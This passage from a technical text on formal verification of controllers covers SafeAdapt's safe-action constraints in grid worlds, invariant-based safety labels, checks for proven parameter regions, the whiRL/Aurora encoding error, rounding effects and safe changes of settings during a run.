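All three reached the goal on the new map every time, so safety on the old map did not reduce success on the new one. The first two rows also show that a high share of correct decisions can be misleading. After unconstrained training, decisions were correct in 88% of critical states, but nine out of ten runs ended in a hole.

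The second environment, Poisoned Apple, is a 5×5 grid in which the agent collects safe apples and avoids poisoned ones. Here the network has no input that identifies the current task. SafeAdapt again chose a safe action in all critical states, compared with 93% for both alternatives. All runs on the old task were safe with every method, so the alternatives' unsafe choices must have been in states that those runs didn't visit. On the new task, SafeAdapt and unconstrained training both earned a reward of 0.96, and elastic weight consolidation earned 0.86.

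An agent can stay safe but perform worse, because it can avoid every poisoned apple without collecting all the good ones. On the old apple task, SafeAdapt's reward fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with unconstrained training. The box also isn't guaranteed to contain a parameter setting that performs well on either task.

A scaling test used Frozen Lake maps with holes arranged along a diagonal:

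| Map | Safe choices, unconstrained | Safe choices, elastic weight consolidation | Safe choices, SafeAdapt | SafeAdapt's success on the new map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6×6 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8×8 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The alternatives always succeeded on the new maps, so the restriction began to reduce performance at 8×8. The paper states that all results cover 10 seeds, but ten runs that each either succeed or fail can't produce a success rate of 0.88, which fits seven successes in eight runs.

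These maps are tiny, with at most 64 cells, but the networks are much larger than those in the previous section. The Frozen Lake controllers have two hidden layers of 64 units, with 4,096 weights between those layers alone. Bound propagation works on them partly because each state is a single known input, so only the weights vary.

### When a list of safe actions is enough

The labels cover only one step, but the guarantee covers runs of any length because "not yet unsafe" is an inductive invariant for every setting in the box. A run starts in a state that isn't unsafe. In each such state, either the controller picks an action from the list or every action is safe, so the next state isn't unsafe either. Since this invariant doesn't depend on the weights, they may even change within the box during a run.

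The argument requires correct labels, a finite set of states that the method can check one by one, and at least one safe action in every critical state. Frozen Lake meets the last requirement if moves go where the agent intends, because the agent can always return to the cell it came from.

Suppose a car is approaching a wall and can't reverse. At every step, it lowers its speed by 1, keeps it or raises it by 1, then moves forward by its new speed. With 7 metres left and a speed of 3, all three actions avoid the wall on the next step, so the one-step labels allow all three. But if the car speeds up to 4, it has 3 metres left. Braking then brings it to the wall with a speed of 3, and if it brakes again, it still moves 2 metres and crashes.

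In the last state before the crash, the list of safe actions is empty, so the method's requirement fails. The engineer has to exclude the earlier states from which a crash is unavoidable. Leaving only the last state out of the data would not help, because the controller could still drive into it.

A car with speed v needs v(v − 1)/2 metres to stop under full braking. The states with at least this much distance left form an invariant if the controller chooses only actions that stay inside it. This gives a stricter list. At a speed of 3, the minimum distances are:

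| Action | One-step label | Label from the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| brake | 2 m | 3 m |
| keep speed | 3 m | 6 m |
| speed up | 4 m | 10 m |

With 7 metres left, speeding up is no longer on the list of allowed actions. Braking is always allowed inside the invariant, so no list is empty, and SafeAdapt's argument holds again with "outside the invariant" in place of "unsafe". As future work, the paper suggests taking labels from a shield. Labels could also come from Neider and Markgraf's winning sets, since every state in such a set has at least one action that keeps the system inside it.

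For continuous states, an engineer could divide the invariant into cells, as in the tank table, and list the actions that are safe from every point in each cell. Bound propagation would then have to cover an interval of states as well as the weight box, which makes the limits looser and the provable boxes smaller.

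## Checking a region before using it

To check a region such as 3 ≤ p ≤ 6 for the tank, the recipient also needs the model's formulas, the inductive invariant and a statement of whether the region is exact or an inner approximation. If the region came from a process that removes unsafe settings and was interrupted, it may still contain unsafe ones, and the recipient should reject it without further checks. Otherwise, the checks below go roughly from least to most laborious.

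| Check | Warning sign | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| prove the three invariant conditions again with a second solver | a query has a solution | a bug in the first tool, or a copying error |
| write the formulas again from the description in words | the verdict changes | a wrong formula |
| simulate settings just outside an exact region | no violation | the region is not exact, or the simulator differs from the model |
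| look for settings with no initial state or no next step | the region contains some | constraints that exclude the dangerous runs |
| bound the controller's rounding error | the setting is closer to the border than the error | a proof over exact numbers for a controller that rounds |
| follow the motion between samples | a limit is crossed in the middle of a step | a model that covers only the ends of each step |
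| test a learned plant model on new data | a next state outside the error band | a band that is too narrow |
| compare the invariants of different settings | a state is in one and not in another | a proof for constant settings, used while settings change |

### Proving the conditions again

For the tank with the invariant 1 ≤ x ≤ 9, the three queries are:

- start: 3 ≤ p ≤ 6 ∧ 4 ≤ x ≤ 6 ∧ (x < 1 ∨ x > 9)
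- step: 3 ≤ p ≤ 6 ∧ 1 ≤ x ≤ 9 ∧ T ∧ (x′ < 1 ∨ x′ > 9)
- safety: 3 ≤ p ≤ 6 ∧ 1 ≤ x ≤ 9 ∧ (x < 1 ∨ x > 9)

The second solver should return "unsatisfiable" for all three queries. If someone had miscopied the region as 3 ≤ p ≤ 7, the step query would have a solution, such as p = 7 and x = 6.5.

Checking a region is usually much less work than finding it, because the invariant is already available. The check is the same whether the region came from ParamIC3, box splitting or a guess. If the region consists of several boxes with different invariants, each box needs its own three queries.

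The same precaution makes sense for neural networks. In *Reinfier and Reintrainer*, Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024) recommend comparing the results of several network verifiers, and their tool Reinfier can use DNNV, Marabou and Verisig. But if two solvers receive the same formulas, any mistake in those formulas will affect both results.

### The encoding error in whiRL

whiRL 2.0 has two proofs about Aurora, the neural network that controls how fast a computer sends data. The slower proof was supposed to show that Aurora eventually lowers its sending rate if network conditions stay poor. Conditions are "poor" when delays are close to their minimum but packets leave the sender at least twice as fast as they arrive, so at least half are lost or held up.

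Yang and colleagues rewrote this property in their own notation and got the opposite result. Using Reinfier, they found that Aurora can keep its rate steady or raise it for as long as these conditions last. After they reported the discrepancy, whiRL's developers confirmed that their own published result was a mistake. Yang and colleagues attribute the mistake to a wrong encoding of the property, but they don't say which constraint was wrong.

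Their version limits the ratio between sending and arrival rates to 100, while the version Amir and colleagues published has no upper limit. The limit can't explain the difference, because a counterexample inside the smaller range is also inside the larger one.

The corrected guarantee is much weaker. Yang and colleagues raised the lower limit on the ratio until the property held, at about 50. Aurora is therefore guaranteed to slow down eventually if only 1% to 2% of packets get through, but not if half do. The limits of 50 and 100 also fit a finding by Amir and colleagues that some copies of Aurora failed only when the largest recent ratio was at least twice the smallest.

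The other proof, that Aurora eventually raises its rate under excellent conditions, is also doubtful. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, both tools found this property false, and neither paper explains the conflict. Both tools did prove a weaker property, that Aurora doesn't stay at its current rate forever, and the published proof may have been about that one. Until someone resolves the conflict, neither Aurora proof should count as established.

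Reinfier can use Marabou, the same verifier as whiRL, so switching solvers alone would probably not have exposed the mistake. A second team exposed it by writing the formulas independently. Yang and colleagues credit their notation, a short script with one block for the assumptions and one for the expected result, although they have an obvious interest in saying so.

Recorded runs are also a useful test of the formulas. For the tank at p = 7, the run 5.5, 8.5, 6.5, 9.5 should satisfy the start formula and every step formula, then violate the safety property. If the solver rejects a step, the model excludes something the tank can do.

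### Simulating just outside the border

Every setting outside an exact region is unsafe, so a simulation there should be able to produce a violation. For the tank, suitable test settings are p = 2.99 and p = 6.01.

Testing random starting levels is a poor way to find these violations. With p = 6.01, the tank overflows only if it reaches a level between 6 and 6.01 and pumps from there. Since every step changes the level by a whole number, a run that overflows must start between 4 and 4.01 or between 5 and 5.01. These two intervals make up 1% of the allowed starting levels, so 100 random runs would miss the problem about 37% of the time.

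It is better to fix p at 6.01 and use bounded model checking to find a run, such as 5.005, 8.005, 6.005, 9.005. The engineer then replays this run on the real controller code connected to a simulated tank. If the code behaves differently, the model does not match it, and the proof may not apply to the code.

Violations can take longer to appear as the test setting gets closer to the border. In the earlier example of a tank that gains p at every step, p = 0.001 breaks the limit only after 10,001 steps. If a search finds no violation, either it covered too few steps or the region is smaller than the exact one. A region that is too small is still safe to use. This check can't show whether an inner approximation is correct, because settings outside it may also be safe.

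### Settings that are safe because nothing happens

If a model allows no runs for some setting, no run can violate the safety property, and the setting counts as safe. Suppose someone adds "the start level is below p" to the tank model, perhaps to describe a tank that always begins by pumping:

start: 4 ≤ x ≤ 6 ∧ x < p.

The exact region of this model is p ≤ 6, which includes p = 2 and even p = −100. For p ≤ 4, no level satisfies the start formula, so the solver has nothing to check. In the original model, every threshold below 3 is unsafe.

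Eliminating x from "there is an x that satisfies the start formula" finds such settings. Here this gives p > 4, and intersecting it with the region leaves 4 < p ≤ 6.

However, the check covers only some of the starting levels for the remaining settings. At p = 4.5, for example, the model includes only levels from 4 to just below 4.5, although the real tank can start anywhere up to 6. Including every intended starting level requires p > 6, which no setting in the region satisfies. The added condition therefore doesn't belong in the model if the controller has to handle all levels from 4 to 6.

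The step formula can hide violations in the same way. If it includes the limits 1 ≤ x′ ≤ 9, as in an earlier section, every threshold is "safe", because a run that is about to break a limit simply ends. The levels at which this happens are

6 < x < p, where pumping would overflow the tank, and p ≤ x < 3, where draining would take it too low.

Eliminating x shows that such levels exist within the limits exactly when p > 6 or p < 3. Removing these settings leaves the correct region, 3 ≤ p ≤ 6. In other models a dead end may be unreachable, so finding one is a reason to check the step formula but does not prove that the setting is unsafe.

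With a disturbance, the check has to be stricter and confirm that a next step exists for every allowed level and every allowed disturbance. Suppose rain and leaks change the level by up to 0.5, and the step formula still contains the limits. At p = 5.8 and level 5.7, pumping leads to a level between 8.2 and 9.2. The formula excludes disturbances above 0.3 because they would push the level past the upper limit. A next step still exists for the other disturbances, so a search for dead ends does not detect the problem.

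The wrong inequalities for negative inputs in the section on weight boxes hide cases from the solver in the same way.

### Exact numbers and rounded numbers

A proof in linear real arithmetic is about exact numbers, but most controllers store rounded ones, and rounding can move a setting outside the safe region. For example, if the region's upper limit is 0.1, a setting of 0.1 stored as a 32-bit floating-point number becomes about 0.1000000015, which is just outside. The check should therefore use the value that the controller stores.

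Rounding also affects the controller's decisions. Suppose the tank's controller rounds its level reading to the nearest half, so the reading can be wrong by up to 0.25. It may then pump at any level below p + 0.25 and drain at any level from p − 0.25 upwards. The invariant 1 ≤ x ≤ 9 still proves that thresholds from 3.25 to 5.75 are safe. In general, if the reading is wrong by at most e, the provable region is 3 + e ≤ p ≤ 6 − e. With 32-bit numbers, e is less than a millionth for levels this small, so a threshold any sensible distance inside the border is safe.

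The error can be far larger inside a network. Take a network that passes the level reading on to the threshold controller:

ReLU(x + 1,000,000,000) − 1,000,000,000.

In exact arithmetic, the network outputs x for every level x from 1 to 9, so the region 3 ≤ p ≤ 6 is still correct. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a billion are 64 apart, so the sum rounds to exactly a billion for all of these levels and the network outputs 0. The controller therefore always pumps, and the tank overflows at every threshold in the supposedly safe region.

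This network is contrived, but large intermediate values that nearly cancel are a warning sign in any network. The order of additions also matters. In 32-bit floating point, adding a billion to 3 and then subtracting a billion gives 0, but if the two billions cancel before the 3 is added, the result is 3. A verifier that adds numbers in a different order from the deployed controller can therefore compute a different output for the same input.

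Verifiers that use floating-point numbers can make the same error themselves. For levels from 1 to 9, bound propagation with ordinary 32-bit rounding gives 0 as both the lower and upper limit on this network's output, although the exact output is between 1 and 9. To avoid this error, a verifier has to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Here that gives a range of 0 to 64, which is correct but too wide to prove anything useful.

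Replaying a false counterexample caused by rounding shows that nothing goes wrong, but a real violation that the verifier discards because of rounding is harder to notice, since the result looks like any other proof. For linear models, the first check guards against such missed violations if the second solver calculates with exact fractions. For networks, the engineer should find out whether the verifier rounds its limits outwards and, if it doesn't, leave some distance between those limits and the safety limits.

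### Between two samples

The tank model assumes that the pump raises the level steadily by 3. If the pump instead adds 5 in the first half of each step and an outlet then releases 2, the step formula x′ = x + 3 is still correct. So is the proof that 3 ≤ p ≤ 6 keeps the level between 1 and 9 at the end of every step. But at p = 5, a tank that starts at 4.5 reaches 9.5 halfway through the first step.

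Adding the highest level during a step to the model, and requiring that it also stay within the limits, catches this. For a pumping step, the highest level is x + 5, which must be at most 9 for every level x below p. This reduces the exact region to 3 ≤ p ≤ 4.

If the level's path during a step is unknown, a limit on how fast it changes may help. A level that goes from a to b in time h, and never changes faster than r, can't rise above (a + b + r·h)/2 in that time. In the example, the pump adds 5 in half a step, so r is 10 per step and the bound for a pumping step is x + 6.5. This bound is too crude because it allows only thresholds up to 2.5, which are too low for draining.

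Shorter control steps can make the proof harder. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) studies a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Earlier work on this system assumed one steering decision per second. More frequent decisions normally improve control, but they reduced the area that existing methods could prove safe, because each extra step adds approximation error.

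ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues therefore treat the controller as acting continuously. They divide the states into cells and, for each cell, replace the network with a linear formula plus an error band. The formula has to be valid wherever the aircraft can go during a time step, and nobody knows that area before doing the calculation. So the method guesses it first:

1. Simulate some runs from the cell and draw a region around their start and end points.
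2. Enlarge the region by a chosen percentage, then fit the formula and its error band to the network there.
3. Compute every state that the aircraft can reach during the step, including those between its start and end.
4. If any of these states is outside the region, enlarge the region and repeat.

The last step is the one to reuse when checking a region of parameters. If a model is valid only in a certain range, the check must include a proof that the system stays in that range throughout each step. The aircraft result applies to continuous steering, so a digital controller that acts at intervals would need a separate check.

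### The error band of a learned plant model

If the plant model comes from data, an error band that is too narrow makes the region too large. For example, if a tank model's developers claimed an error of at most 0.2 but new measurements differ from its predictions by 0.4, the region shrinks from 3.2–5.8 to 3.4–5.6.

The test needs recorded steps that were not used to fit the model. One next state outside the band is enough to refute the band. If 3,000 independent new steps all stay inside, we can conclude only that the probability of leaving the band is below about 0.1% per step, with 95% confidence. At that rate, Wang and Zhu's bound guarantees only about an 82% probability of 200 safe steps.

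Checking a region of settings also requires data from a wider range of states than checking a single setting. At p = 5, the tank only visits levels from 3 to 8. Data recorded at this setting doesn't show the model's error between 1 and 3 or between 8 and 9, levels the tank reaches at p = 3 and p = 6. The test data should therefore cover the whole invariant, not just the states that the current controller visits.

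Sometimes there is no error band to test, as with the camera in the aircraft study. A generative network stands in for the camera and produces 8-by-16-pixel images from the aircraft's position and heading. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues note that no established method describes all the images a real camera might deliver, so their proof covers only the generated images. The error band around their linear formulas is easier to check because both the formula and the network are known, although existing network verifiers had difficulty with some of the queries.

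### Changing the setting during a run

The definition of a safe region assumes that the setting stays constant during a run. A system with four states shows what can happen if the setting changes. The system starts in state 0, and state 3 is unsafe.

- Under setting A, it goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0.
- Under setting B, it goes from 0 to 2 and back to 0. From state 1, it would go to 3.

Both settings are safe from state 0, since B never reaches state 1 by itself. But if an operator switches from A to B while the system is in state 1, the next state is 3.

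The failure occurs because A and B have no shared invariant. The set {0, 1} proves A safe, and {0, 2} proves B safe. A shared invariant would have to contain 0, then 1 because A moves from 0 to 1, and then the unsafe state 3 because B moves from 1 to 3. Changing the setting is safe in any state that belongs to the new setting's invariant, so the operator can change from A to B in state 0.

The tank has a shared invariant, 1 ≤ x ≤ 9, for all thresholds from 3 to 6. An operator can therefore change the threshold within this region at any time and as often as necessary.

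It matters which invariant comes with the region. For 4 ≤ p ≤ 5, the set p − 2 ≤ x < p + 3 is also a valid proof, but it moves with the threshold. To see whether it permits changes from any threshold p to any other threshold q in the region, ask the solver for a level in the first invariant but outside the second:

4 ≤ p ≤ 5 ∧ 4 ≤ q ≤ 5 ∧ p − 2 ≤ x < p + 3 ∧ (x < q − 2 ∨ x ≥ q + 3).

One solution is p = 5, q = 4 and x = 7.5. With this invariant alone, the operator would have to wait until the level is below 7 before lowering the threshold to 4, but the shared invariant shows that the wait is unnecessary. A solution to the query is therefore a reason to look for a looser invariant that doesn't mention the parameter before restricting when operators may change the setting.
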